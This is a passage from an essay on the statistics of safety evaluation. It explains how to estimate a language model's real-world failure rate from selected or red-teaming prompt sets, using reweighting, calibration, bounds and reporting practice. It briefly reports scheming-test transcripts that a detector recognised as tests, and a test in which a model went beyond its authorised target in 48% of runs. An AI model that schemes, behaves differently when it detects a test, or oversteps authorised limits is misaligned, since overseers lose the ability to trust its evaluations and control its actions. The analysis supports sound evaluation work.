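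Both methods can make the estimate of f(x) more accurate for a given prompt, but neither gives any information about P(x). If a tester chose the prompt because it was vivid, estimating its failure rate more precisely doesn't remove that selection bias. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request can change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, and they call a single request's estimate a poor guide to behaviour in deployment. They also forecast the average and worst-case harm on unseen requests, but, as with Jones and colleagues, these have to resemble the requests in the test.

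### Dangerous traffic for automated vehicles

Engineers who test automated vehicles have made more progress on a similar problem. Crashes are so rare that a car would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles in ordinary traffic to show that it is as safe as a human driver. Engineers can produce crashes faster by staging dangerous situations, but the crash rate then depends on what they stage.

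Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, began by measuring P from records of real highway driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They divided what a driver can do in each second into 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, and 31 levels of acceleration or braking. They then counted how often drivers chose each action in each traffic situation. Their naturalistic environment, which stands in for real traffic, is a simulation in which all the other cars act with these frequencies.

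They then made the simulation more dangerous. At each moment, for every action a nearby car could take, they multiplied the action's natural frequency by the chance that it would cause a crash with the car under test. If one car stood out, they again used defensive mixing, drawing its next action from a mix of the natural frequencies and this product. The other cars kept behaving naturally. Only about 1.5% to 1.7% of nearby cars' manoeuvres came from the altered mix.

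A simulated crash's weight is the product of P/Q over the altered actions. If drivers in some situation cut in front of another car once in 10,000 opportunities, and the simulation makes them do so half the time, a crash after one such cut-in counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. Unaltered actions have a ratio of 1, so they don't change the product. This solves a problem with importance sampling over long sequences, where multiplying thousands of ratios would make the weights very uneven.

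In 2023, Feng, three of these colleagues and others extended the method in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by training a neural network to decide when the surrounding cars should do something dangerous. The table gives a result from each study for a simulated driving system, where one test is a 400-metre drive.

| Study | Crashes per test, dangerous traffic, unweighted | Crashes per test, naturalistic traffic | Tests needed in naturalistic traffic | Tests needed in dangerous traffic |
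|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 2021 | 4.6% | about 0.000016% | 141 million | 23,200 |
| Feng and colleagues, 2023 | 0.32% | 0.000016% | 190 million | 91,000 |

The unweighted crash rates are about 285,000 and 20,000 times the naturalistic ones, much larger ratios than those between OpenAI's Challenging Prompts and ChatGPT traffic. The engineers could correct for this oversampling because they knew the weight of every crash. After weighting, both studies recovered the naturalistic rate within their target precision, overall and for each type of crash, with thousands of times fewer tests.

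The agreement is with a simulation, so how well it applies to real traffic depends on how good the simulation is. The 2021 study used only records from highways in daylight, on dry roads, at speeds between 20 and 40 metres per second, so its crash rates don't cover rain, darkness or city streets. Reweighting can't supply situations missing from the records, just as a replay of past conversations can't include the Temporary Chats that OpenAI excludes. More measurement can reduce the gap. CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), a notice from the transport research centre that helped fund the later study, describes sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit that record the type, speed and direction of every road user.

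### What language models lack

Testers of language models can't simply copy this method, because nobody can assign a probability to each message a user might send. A driver has 33 options in a given second, and millions of recorded seconds show how often drivers take each one. A long message may never have been sent before, so counting past messages gives it a count of zero or one. Testers who write prompts by hand or generate them with a model therefore lack P(x), the numerator of the weight, and usually haven't recorded Q(x), the denominator, either. They can estimate the weights afterwards, but less reliably.

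In practice, it is also hard to ensure that Q covers every failing input. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied very small language models, where they could specify the distribution of inputs, and tried to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They point out that importance sampling over inputs needs the exact probability of each input and, for the rarest events, often finds no input that triggers them. The resulting estimate is zero, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence that the model is safe.

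Danger is also more concentrated on the road than in conversation. About 91.5% of fatal injuries in American road crashes in 2018 involved only one or two vehicles, so the engineers could alter one car at a time. In a conversation, a failure may depend on the wording, an earlier message, the language or an attached document, and no one has a short list of the variables that matter. Kim and colleagues had such a list only because they wrote the templates themselves.

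A developer with a log of real use can sample from it instead of estimating how likely a user was to type any particular text. If the log is a fair sample of P, every conversation in it starts with the same weight, and the developer needs to know only the chance of selecting each one. For example, the developer could score every conversation for risk with a classifier that takes little compute, select one in ten of the high-scoring conversations and one in 10,000 of the rest, replay both groups with the new model, and weight their failures by 10 and 10,000 respectively.

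The saving depends mainly on what share of failures the classifier misses. For a failure that happens once in a million conversations, plain sampling needs about 100 million conversations to estimate the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. If the classifier flags 1% of conversations and these contain 90% of the failures, the best mix of flagged and unflagged conversations needs about 17 million. If they contain 99% of the failures, it needs about 4 million. The remaining failures are scattered through the other 99% of traffic, each with a large weight, and the developer has to replay millions of ordinary conversations to find enough of them.

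## Reweighting a prompt set that already exists

Most prompt sets come with no record of each input's chance of selection, so an evaluator who wants a failure rate for ordinary use has to work out the weights afterwards.

### Averaging by type

Survey researchers face the same problem when they know a population's make-up but could not control who answered. Their standard remedy is post-stratification. For a prompt set it has three steps:

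1. Divide inputs into types, using a rule that works on test prompts and real conversations alike.
2. Estimate each type's share of real use, usually by applying the rule to a random sample of conversations.
3. Calculate the failure rate on the test prompts of each type, and average these rates according to the shares.

If Wₖ is the share of type k in real use and fₖ is the failure rate on test prompts of that type, the estimate is

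F̂ = Σ Wₖ fₖ.

The number of prompts of each type now affects only the precision of the estimate. In the hypothetical chat service, 0.98 × 0.01% + 0.019 × 1% + 0.001 × 20% comes to the true rate of 0.049%.

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) applies the method to a benchmark whose questions a program had rewritten in different styles. The rewriting failed more often on some questions than on others, so the new set could contain too many easy ones. The remedy was to group the original questions by difficulty (the average score of all the models tested), calculate each model's score within each group, and weight the groups by their shares of the original benchmark. Those shares were known exactly because the original benchmark was a finished list of questions.

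The shares of ordinary use are harder to get. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which estimates how common AI-generated pages are in crawls of the web, lists a known population make-up as one of the assumptions of post-stratification. That study counted the pages in some groups and estimated the rest from a separate sample. An evaluator of a chatbot usually has to estimate every share by classifying conversations, and small errors matter a great deal for rare types. If the classifier wrongly puts one ordinary conversation in a hundred into type C, type C's share appears to be 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and the estimated failure rate rises to about 0.25%, five times the true one.

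Reweighting requires a failure rate for every type of prompt, including the dull ones. Yu and colleagues proposed a correction that multiplies each category's failure rate by its prevalence. It covers four harmful categories that together make up about 7% of WildChat queries. Treating the sum of the four products as an overall failure rate would mean assuming that the model never fails on the other 93%.

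### What 1,000 prompts are worth

The calculation so far has used each type's true failure rate, which an evaluator has to estimate from the prompts. Suppose the set has 1,000 prompts in the tester's proportions, and that type A, everyday use, produces no failures, as it will in 99 out of 100 such sets. The upper bounds in the table are one-sided 95% limits.

| Type | Prompts | Failures | Conversations per million that each prompt represents | Upper bound on the type's failure rate | Contribution to the overall upper bound |
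|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, everyday | 100 | 0 | 9,800 | 2.95% | 2.89 points |
| B, sensitive | 300 | 3 | 63 | 2.6% | 0.05 points |
| C, pressing | 600 | 120 | 1.7 | 23% | 0.02 points |

The estimate is 0.039%, a little below the true rate, but the upper bound is about 3%, some 60 times the true rate. Nearly all of that bound comes from the everyday prompts, and the set has only a hundred of them because nobody found them interesting enough to collect more. A hundred passes can't rule out a failure rate of 2% or 3% on everyday requests, which make up 98% of use.

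The 600 vivid prompts barely change the bound. Type C is so rare that it could add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate even if the model failed on every such request. Adding 10,000 more type C prompts would therefore leave the bound at about 3%, while adding 2,900 more everyday prompts without a failure would cut it to about 0.17%.

The effective sample size summarises the loss. If wᵢ is the weight of prompt i, it is

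n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Here the weights are 9.8 for type A, 0.063 for type B and 0.0017 for type C, and the formula gives about 104. A random sample of 104 conversations with no failures would give an upper bound of 2.8%, close to the one above. The formula uses only the weights, so it treats every prompt's result as equally noisy. Results on everyday requests are less noisy than the rest because those requests almost always pass. That is why the table in the previous section implied that the set was worth about 500 random conversations for estimating the rate. But an evaluator who has seen no everyday failures doesn't know how rare they are, and so cannot claim the larger figure.

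Even correct weights can leave too little data if a few items carry most of the weight. *PowerBench* (2026), which measures bias in how language models respond to requests that would shift power, weights 24 models by their share of real requests. GPT-5.6 Luna gets 40% of the weight, which reduces the effective number of models to 5.3. Without it, the effective number is 12.4. *PowerBench* repeats every usage-weighted analysis without that model and finds that its results on nationality, AI agents and language hold. It keeps the model in the main results because the imbalance reflects how people use the models. Evaluators can run the same check on prompts by dropping the most heavily weighted ones and seeing whether the failure rate changes much.

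### Selection within a type

Post-stratification also requires that testers chose the prompts within each type without regard to whether the model would fail on them. Prompt sets often don't meet this condition.

Suppose 2% of sensitive requests are hard, and the model fails on half of these and never on the other 98%. The failure rate for type B is then 1%, as before. If the makers collected their 300 type B prompts by keeping the ones that an earlier, similar model had failed, all 300 are hard and the measured rate is 50%. The share of type B is still 1.9%, so the estimate becomes 0.0098% + 0.95% + 0.02%, or 0.98%, which is 20 times the true rate even though every share is correct.

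The covariance formula from the first section applies here within each type. Let rₖ(x) be input x's share of the type k test prompts divided by its share of real type k requests. The estimate then settles at

F(P) + Σ Wₖ Covₖ(rₖ, f),

where Covₖ is the covariance among real requests of type k. The second term is the bias that weighting leaves in place. The evaluator can't estimate it from the set, because the prompts that would reveal it are the ones the makers left out.

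Splitting type B into hard and easy requests would solve the problem in the example if the evaluator could recognise the hard ones and count them in real conversations. But the set contains no easy type B prompts, so the evaluator would also have to find some. Finer types always bring this difficulty, because each type has fewer prompts, the evaluator has to estimate its share of real conversations, and some types will have no prompts.

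### Matching on a noisy measure

The rule that assigns inputs to types makes mistakes, and even random mistakes can bias the result. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, worked out how this happened with ImageNet, a widely used image recognition test. Benjamin Recht and colleagues had built a new test set for it in 2019, as similar to the original as they could make it, and models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it.

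Recht and colleagues had controlled for how clear the images were. They showed each candidate image to about ten people and recorded its selection frequency, the share who agreed that it matched its label. They did the same for a subset of the original images, then sampled candidates so that the selection frequencies of the two sets matched. By their measurements, the average was 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones.

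Ten votes give only a rough estimate of an image's quality. The candidates came from a photo-sharing site and included many poor images, whereas ImageNet's makers had already removed most of theirs. A candidate with eight votes out of ten is therefore quite likely to be a mediocre image that scored high by chance, while an original with eight votes is more likely to be a good image that scored low by chance. Matching images by votes pairs worse candidates with better originals. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and treating those that always land heads as equivalent to two-headed coins, a mistake that only more flips would expose.

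In a simple model of the process, the matched set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool. If selection frequencies in the pool follow a symmetric bell-like curve (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2) and n people judge each image, the intended distribution makes up n/(n + 4) of the mixture. This share is 71% with ten judges and 91% with forty, and it approaches 100% as the number of judges grows.

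Engstrom and colleagues then had forty people judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were less clear after all. Reweighting with the fresh judgements cut the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. This estimate still has the same bias, because forty votes are noisy too. A standard small-sample correction reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and a model that treated the true frequencies as unknown reduced it to 3.6, with a margin of 1.5. About 70% of the apparent drop therefore came from the matching. The rest could reflect real differences between the image sets or unmodelled noise, such as differences in how strict the judges were.

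The same mechanism can badly distort a post-stratified failure rate. Suppose a classifier mistakes 5% of type C requests for everyday ones and makes no other errors. In traffic the effect is negligible, since type C is so rare. In the test set, 30 of the 600 type C prompts are counted with the 100 everyday ones, and about six of those 30 are failures. The "everyday" failure rate is then 6 in 130, or 4.6%, and it receives 98% of the weight. The overall estimate is also about 4.6%, more than 90 times the true rate. The classifier mislabels the same share of type C requests in both mixes, but type C makes up far more of the test set than of traffic.

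The evaluator can prevent this by having people relabel the 130 prompts that the classifier called everyday. They need to judge the prompts afresh, because the original label put each prompt in the group. The difficulty groups in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* are also noisy, though averaging over all the models makes them less noisy than groups based on any one model's scores would be.

### Weights from a classifier

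An evaluator who has a sample of real conversations but no good way to divide them into types can use a classifier to estimate the weights. The evaluator mixes the test prompts with an equal number of real ones and trains the classifier to tell them apart. Each test prompt's weight is the estimated probability that it is real divided by the estimated probability that it is from the test. If the classifier gives a test prompt a 20% chance of being real, the weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, because similar prompts are about a quarter as common in real use as in the test set. If the numbers of test and real prompts differ, the evaluator rescales the weights.

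This works if the two sets overlap enough that the classifier often can't tell which one a prompt came from. When it can nearly always tell them apart, the weights become unreliable. For example, if one classifier gives a prompt a 1% chance of being real and another gives it 0.1%, both classify it as a test prompt, but their weights for it differ by a factor of ten. Most test prompts also get a weight near zero, so the few that happen to look ordinary dominate the average. Reweighting also can't represent real inputs that resemble nothing in the test set.

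Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) showed in *Mandoline* that a difference between the test examples and the real ones can distort the weights even if it doesn't affect the model's performance. They simulated data in which all the real examples had an irrelevant feature but only a small fraction of the test examples did. When that fraction was small enough, using the classifier's weights produced a larger error than making no correction. Benchmark prompts could have many such features. If testers write in tidy sentences and users don't, a classifier will rely on the tidiness whether or not it affects how often the model fails.

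There is some evidence that safety tests overlap poorly with ordinary use. In the work on evaluation awareness described earlier, a detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 99.99% of about 10,000 transcripts from scheming tests as tests, and roughly one as a real conversation. Reweighting the transcripts by those classifications would put almost all the weight on that one. The detector read the model's replies as well as the prompts and wasn't built to produce weights, so a classifier trained on prompts alone might find more overlap. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts should overlap with ordinary use much better than invented scenarios do.

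Chen and colleagues propose that the evaluator write simple yes-or-no rules to capture how the two sets differ in ways likely to affect performance. An algorithm then estimates weights from the answers, ignoring irrelevant differences. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in estimating a model's accuracy on the target data.

| How the target data differed from the test data | No correction | Classifier weights | Weights from rules |
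|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry photos were 30% of the target and 1% of the test (ResNet-50 models) | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Online comments mentioned identity groups in different proportions | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Inference problems came from many genres instead of one, with three possible answers | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| The same problems, with two possible answers | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

The classifier worked well when the researchers created the difference themselves by changing a known mix. When the data came from two separately built sets of problems, it barely helped in one case and made things worse in the other. An evaluator comparing a benchmark with real conversations is also working with data from two separate sources.

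How well rules work depends on whether the evaluator knows which features matter. In a harder experiment, Chen and colleagues estimated accuracy on HANS, a set of inference problems in which the claim reuses words from the text it is based on. The text does not support the claim in about half of the HANS problems, but in the test data this was true of only 1.7% of the problems with reused words. A single rule that checked for reused words left an error of 16.9 points, because it matched the share of problems with reused words but not the mix of supported and unsupported claims among them. Three further rules reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding the classifier's own weights as another rule reduced it to 0.6. Chen and colleagues had to move 1% of HANS into the test data before they could make any of these estimates.

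All of these experiments concern accuracy, where an error of half a percentage point is excellent. In the worked example, the true failure rate is 0.049%, so even the smallest error in the table, 0.03 points, would be more than half of that rate.

### OpenAI's calibration

A developer with production data from earlier models can skip the weights and learn how test rates relate to production rates. Williams and colleagues did this with Challenging Prompts as a rival to deployment simulation. For each of nine categories they took the failure rate on the selected prompts, x, and the rate in production, q, for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and fitted the line

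log q = α log x + β.

They then used the line to forecast GPT-5.4's production rate from its test rate. If α is 1, production failures rise in proportion to test failures, and β accounts for the large constant factor between the two. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Forecast from Challenging Prompts | Forecast from deployment simulation | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
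| Harassment | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Graphic violence | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The calibration greatly improves on the raw test rates, most of which were 60 to 1,200 times too high. Seven of the nine forecasts are within a factor of about two. For harassment, self-harm and graphic violence, the calibrated forecast was closer than the simulation's.

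Much of this success comes from the production rates used in the fit. Reusing GPT-5.2's production rate would have come closer than the calibrated forecast in five of the nine categories.

Three data points are also very few for fitting a line with two unknowns. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the test rate for sexual content went from 5.4% to 6.6% to 3.9%, while the production rate went from 69.4 to 53.0 to 88.7. The published rates give a negative slope of about −0.96. GPT-5.4 had a higher test rate, 6.7%, so the line predicted a fall in production failures, but they rose. The slope for violent wrongdoing was also negative, about −0.6, and there production failures fell as predicted. A negative slope could be an accident of having only three points, or it could mean that each new model fails on prompts that the set doesn't contain, as in the successor example earlier.

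The two worst forecasts are for categories in which GPT-5.4 passed every test prompt. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Williams and colleagues added half a failure to each count and one to the number of prompts. The adjusted test rate for a model with no failures therefore depends on the size of the set. It is 0.5% for 100 prompts and 0.05% for 1,000. With the slope of about 0.8 that the published rates imply for non-violent wrongdoing, a set ten times as large would make the forecast for such a model about six times lower. For extremism, none of the three earlier models had failed on any prompt either, so the test scores provided essentially no information for the fit.

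In the final comparison, the simulation did better in six of the nine categories. To test its average advantage, Williams and colleagues reversed the signs of the nine differences in all 512 possible ways, and 24 of these favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the actual result (p = 0.047). They say this should not count as confirmatory, because it depends on a correction they made after seeing the outcomes. Before that correction, the simulation did better in eight of the nine categories (p = 0.006). More than half of its final advantage comes from the two categories with a test rate of zero, so the result mainly shows that calibration does not work when a selected set stops producing failures.

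### Bounds when nobody knows the selection

An evaluator who has neither shares nor production data can still calculate which failure rates are compatible with the test result, given a limit on how uneven the selection was.

Without a limit on how much the missing units can differ from the observed ones, the range of possible averages is very wide. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) gives an example with six units, each with a value between 0 and 1. A survey observed three of them, with values 0.1, 0 and 0.2. If the missing three were all 0, the average would be 0.05, and if they were all 1, it would be 0.55. The true average is 0.417. The range narrows if the evaluator assumes that the average of the missing units is within some distance K of the average of the observed ones. With K = 0.2, it runs from 0.05 to 0.2, which excludes the true average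 because the missing values were much higher than the observed ones. For a chatbot, nearly every conversation is a missing unit, so without such an assumption the range is practically 0% to 100%.

*Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) describes a method that Peter Aronow and Donald Lee published in 2013. The method assumes that the most likely input was at most γ times as likely to enter the sample as the least likely one. The evaluator then finds the weights within that limit that give the highest and lowest possible averages. For pass/fail results, these weights count each failure γ times as much as a pass, or each pass γ times as much as a failure, which multiplies or divides the odds of failure by γ. The table applies this to the 12.3% failure rate from the worked example and ignores sampling noise.

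| Largest ratio between selection chances (γ) | Lowest possible failure rate | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 58% |
| 100 | 0.14% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.014% | 99.3% |
| 5,880 (the actual ratio) | 0.0024% | 99.9% |

The range includes the true rate of 0.049% only once γ reaches about 290. An evaluator who considered a hundredfold imbalance a generous allowance would have reported a lower limit almost three times the true rate. If the makers left out some kind of request entirely, no finite γ is large enough.

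In other fields, further assumptions can narrow such ranges. Miratrix and colleagues estimated the average university admission score that Aymara students in northern Chile would have got if all of them had taken the test. With γ = 9, the range was 410 to 591, and assuming symmetrically distributed scores narrowed it to 426 to 578. They note that such assumptions are seldom available for yes-or-no outcomes, so this approach helps little with failure rates.

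The evaluator may be confident only about the direction of the selection. If requests the model fails on were, on average, at least as likely to enter the set as requests it handles well, the covariance is zero or positive, and the failure rate on the test is an upper bound on the true rate. This assumption is reasonable when the set was built from the model's own failures. It can be wrong for a later model, as GPT-5.4's perfect test score on non-violent wrongdoing shows.

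An assumed limit on uneven selection is more useful within types, after the evaluator has corrected for each type's share. If selection within each type was uneven by a factor of at most ten, the upper bound in the worked example rises from 3% to about 23%, again almost entirely because of the hundred everyday prompts. Replacing those prompts with 3,000 randomly drawn everyday requests would remove the need to assume anything about selection within that type. If none of the 3,000 failed, the upper bound on the everyday failure rate would be 0.1%.

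## Reporting and judging a failure rate

The corrections in the previous sections require facts that usually only the makers of a prompt set know, such as how many prompts they rejected or which model they used as a filter. Readers can judge a failure rate only if the makers publish those facts with it.

| What the evaluator publishes | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The claim in one sentence, with the model version, settings and safeguards | Check that the prompts suit that kind of claim (the five kinds described earlier need different prompts) |
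| The target distribution: whose inputs, in which product, over what period, with what exclusions | Decide whether the use they care about falls inside it |
| How each prompt entered the set, with the numbers written, edited and rejected | Work out which way selection pushed the rate |
| Every model that wrote, filtered or graded prompts | Discount comparisons that involve those models or their relatives |
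| The unit: prompt, response, conversation or whole attack | Check that failures and trials use the same unit |
| Exact numbers of failures and trials, by category | Calculate an interval and test differences between models |
| The failure rate at selection and on fresh runs | Separate hard prompts from unlucky ones |
| Families of similar prompts and how closely their results agree | Shrink the sample size accordingly |
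| Any weights, the source of the traffic shares, and the effective sample size | See whether a few prompts decide the result |
| What the evaluator fixed before seeing results, and every later change | Treat the remaining analyses as exploratory |

Kaur proposes a longer template, with 22 fields for each model and category of harm, for evaluators who want to cite a clean result as evidence of safety. It covers the statistics in more detail but has no field for how the prompts entered the set or which models filtered them. Without that information, a reader can check the arithmetic in a completed template but can't tell the direction of the selection bias.

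### Units and counts

Few developers publish the numbers of failures and trials behind their harm rates. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both. None of the documents described how strongly failures were correlated among similar prompts.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, shows why the two numbers need the same unit. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response lies between 0.24% and 1.2%. A claim about use needs the rate per response, which can't be calculated exactly from Anthropic's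 figures.

The choice of unit can also change how large an improvement looks. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that the model's individual factual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response, which gives it more chances to be wrong. Which figure matters more depends on whether someone is checking one fact or forwarding whole answers to a client.

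### What a clean result allows

As calculated earlier, a model that fails on a share f of prompts passes n independent ones with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is 0.57% for 520 prompts, as given in the first section, and 0.14% for 2,100. A good approximation is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The bound applies to prompts like those tested. Extending it to ordinary use requires an assumption linking the test distribution Q to the target distribution P, and the importance weights from earlier sections provide one. If no kind of input is more than w times as common in use as in the test, then

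F(P) = Σ Q(x) [P(x)/Q(x)] f(x) ≤ w F(Q).

In the worked example, everyday requests are 9.8 times as common in traffic as in the test set, so 520 prompts with no failures would put an upper bound of about 5.6% on the failure rate in traffic. If the testers left out some kind of request, this ratio, w, has no limit, and the test can't bound the failure rate in traffic.

How reassuring a clean result is also depends on how common the failure might be. Kaur compares a model that fails on 1% of prompts with one that fails on 0.5%. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely with the safer model, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should become about 93% sure of the lower one. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run is only 1.3 times as likely with the safer model, and that person should be only 56% sure. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% gets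 through 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time.

Even one failure can be reassuring when the failure rates being compared are relatively high. A model that fails on 1% of prompts would fail about five times in 520 on average, so exactly one failure is about seven times as likely from a model that fails on 0.5%.

An evaluator can also choose the number of prompts based on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the two failure rates being compared start out equally likely. Kaur's rule then requires a clean run to be 100 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. Telling 1% from 0.5% takes 915 clean prompts, and telling 0.01% from 0.005% takes about 92,000.

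When red-teamers adapt their attacks, each campaign counts as one attempt, even if an expert tries a hundred prompts and adjusts each to the previous reply. How strongly a failed campaign suggests that a model is safe depends on how often the same campaign would succeed against unsafe and safe models. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model. If it instead breaks 85% of safe models, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against one, so its failure is weak evidence of safety. Red teams can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model known to have the fault. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish this rate.

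In September 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with results from a new test based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%. Readers need the number of runs to interpret the 0%, because 50 clean runs would bound Astra's rate at 5.8% and 5,000 would bound it at 0.06%. Either bound would apply only to situations like those in the test, which OpenAI modelled on one notorious case. Readers would also need to know whether Astra, like Sol, ran without safeguards.

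### Prompts that fail together

The 0.57% bound treats all 520 prompts as independent, but many sets contain families of similar requests, such as the near-duplicates in AdvBench. Prompts in one family tend to pass or fail together. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if results within a family are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With m prompts in each family, the design effect is

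DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and the effective sample size is n/DEFF.

Suppose the 520 prompts form 52 families of ten, with a ρ of 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the set gives about as much precision as 274 independent prompts. With 25 prompts per family, that number would fall to about 153. If ρ were 1, each family would count as a single prompt.

Putting 274 into the formula for zero failures gives a bound of 1.09%, but this is approximate. Kaur notes that the exact interval needs a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a model in which the chance of failure varies between families. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives a bound of about 0.82% in this example.

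A run with no failures gives no information about ρ, because there are no failures that could cluster within families. The evaluator has to estimate ρ from another model that fails on some of the prompts, or assume a high value. The same formula applies to reruns, since ten replies to one prompt form a family of ten.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

An evaluator can select results as well as prompts. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 3%. One run of 100 prompts has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, but five such runs have about a 22% chance of including at least one with no failures. An evaluator who reports only the run with the fewest failures will therefore publish a misleading 95% bound far more than 5% of the time. The evaluator can prevent this by preregistering the hypotheses, prompts or sampling plan, scoring rule and number of runs in a dated public registry before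 seeing any outcomes.

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts of GPT-5.4's failure rates. They also registered the 20 categories, a measurement window from 7 to 21 days after release, three hypotheses, the scoring rule and the statistical tests. When they improved the simulation in April, they filed new forecasts and left the rest of the registration unchanged.

The simulation scored slightly worse overall than the previous model's rates. Its largest loss was on fabricated facts. Its second largest was on calculator hacking, which the team suspects came from a software mismatch that it has since fixed. Without a fixed, registered list of categories, the team could have dropped calculator hacking as a known fault, and the two methods would then have nearly tied.

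The record also lets readers see how much the results changed. In the comparison with Challenging Prompts, the first forecasts gave a p-value of 0.13, compared with the 0.006 and corrected 0.047 reported earlier. Without the disclosure, readers could not have known that the final figure depended on changes made after the first result.

The paper's most favourable comparisons are exploratory, because they cover only categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the registered hypotheses don't include that restriction. It is also slightly unclear whether the registration came before GPT-5.4's release. Williams and colleagues say they first registered on March 6, 2026, before the release, but OpenAI dates the model's system card March 5. This hardly affects the test, because the measurement window opened a week after release.

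Preregistering a test does not make its prompts representative. An evaluator can preregister a set of vivid cases, follow the plan exactly, and get a failure rate that is trustworthy only for vivid cases.

### Wording in system cards

OpenAI now describes its selected prompts more carefully. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 described its Production Benchmarks, the set that later cards call Challenging Prompts, as "conversations representative of production data". A reader could easily have mistaken a failure rate on them for the failure rate in ordinary traffic. By December 2025, OpenAI was warning in the GPT-5.2 card that error rates on the set did not represent average traffic. The GPT-5.5 card repeats the warning and describes the set as "conversations representative of challenging examples from production data". It also cautions that its factuality test, which uses conversations that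 users had flagged for errors, is "not a representative slice of all production traffic".

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and says the evidence comes from challenging production requests and human red-teaming. Because the claim itself is limited to higher-risk scenarios, it is harder to misquote than a number whose caveat appears several lines away.

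OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 give Challenging Prompts scores to three decimal places but not the number of prompts. GPT-5.5 scored 0.925 on extremism, down from 1.000 for GPT-5.4. The lower score could mean 37 passes out of 40 or 370 out of 400. If the models were equally safe, a difference of three failures to none would occur by chance about one time in four, but chance could not plausibly explain 30 failures to none. OpenAI says the declines in most categories are not statistically significant, but it doesn't say which ones are, and readers can't check without the number of prompts.

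### What official guidance asks

In its guide to automated evaluation, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to make tests reflect actual use as far as is practical. If a model will serve customers, for example, the prompt format, interaction style and task complexity should approximate what customers do. The guide calls this external validity, meaning that test results carry over to real conditions. It also advises evaluators who refine a test over several rounds to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

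However, the guide excludes red-teaming, tests of a model's propensities, and the interpretation of results. Vivid cases are most common in red-teaming and propensity tests, and selection bias does the most harm when people interpret the results. An evaluator with a jailbreak rate or a blackmail rate can apply the guide's principle of external validity but gets no specific instructions.

The guide takes some of its principles from a draft by NIST, the US standards agency. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NIST's January announcement of the draft, describes the practices as preliminary and says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. An evaluator who uses the NIST statistical models mentioned in the first section should state whether an interval covers only the benchmark's own questions or all similar ones. Neither kind of interval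 applies to ordinary use unless users ask similar questions in similar proportions.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. According to the International Network's guide, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A fixed set of difficult prompts can be highly reproducible, but to demonstrate external validity, the developer would also have to argue how the prompts relate to the situations its claim covers.

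### One published rate, line by line

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports a score of 0.822 on the Challenging Prompts for harassment, which is a failure rate of 17.8%. The table shows an assessment of this rate based on the list at the start of this section.

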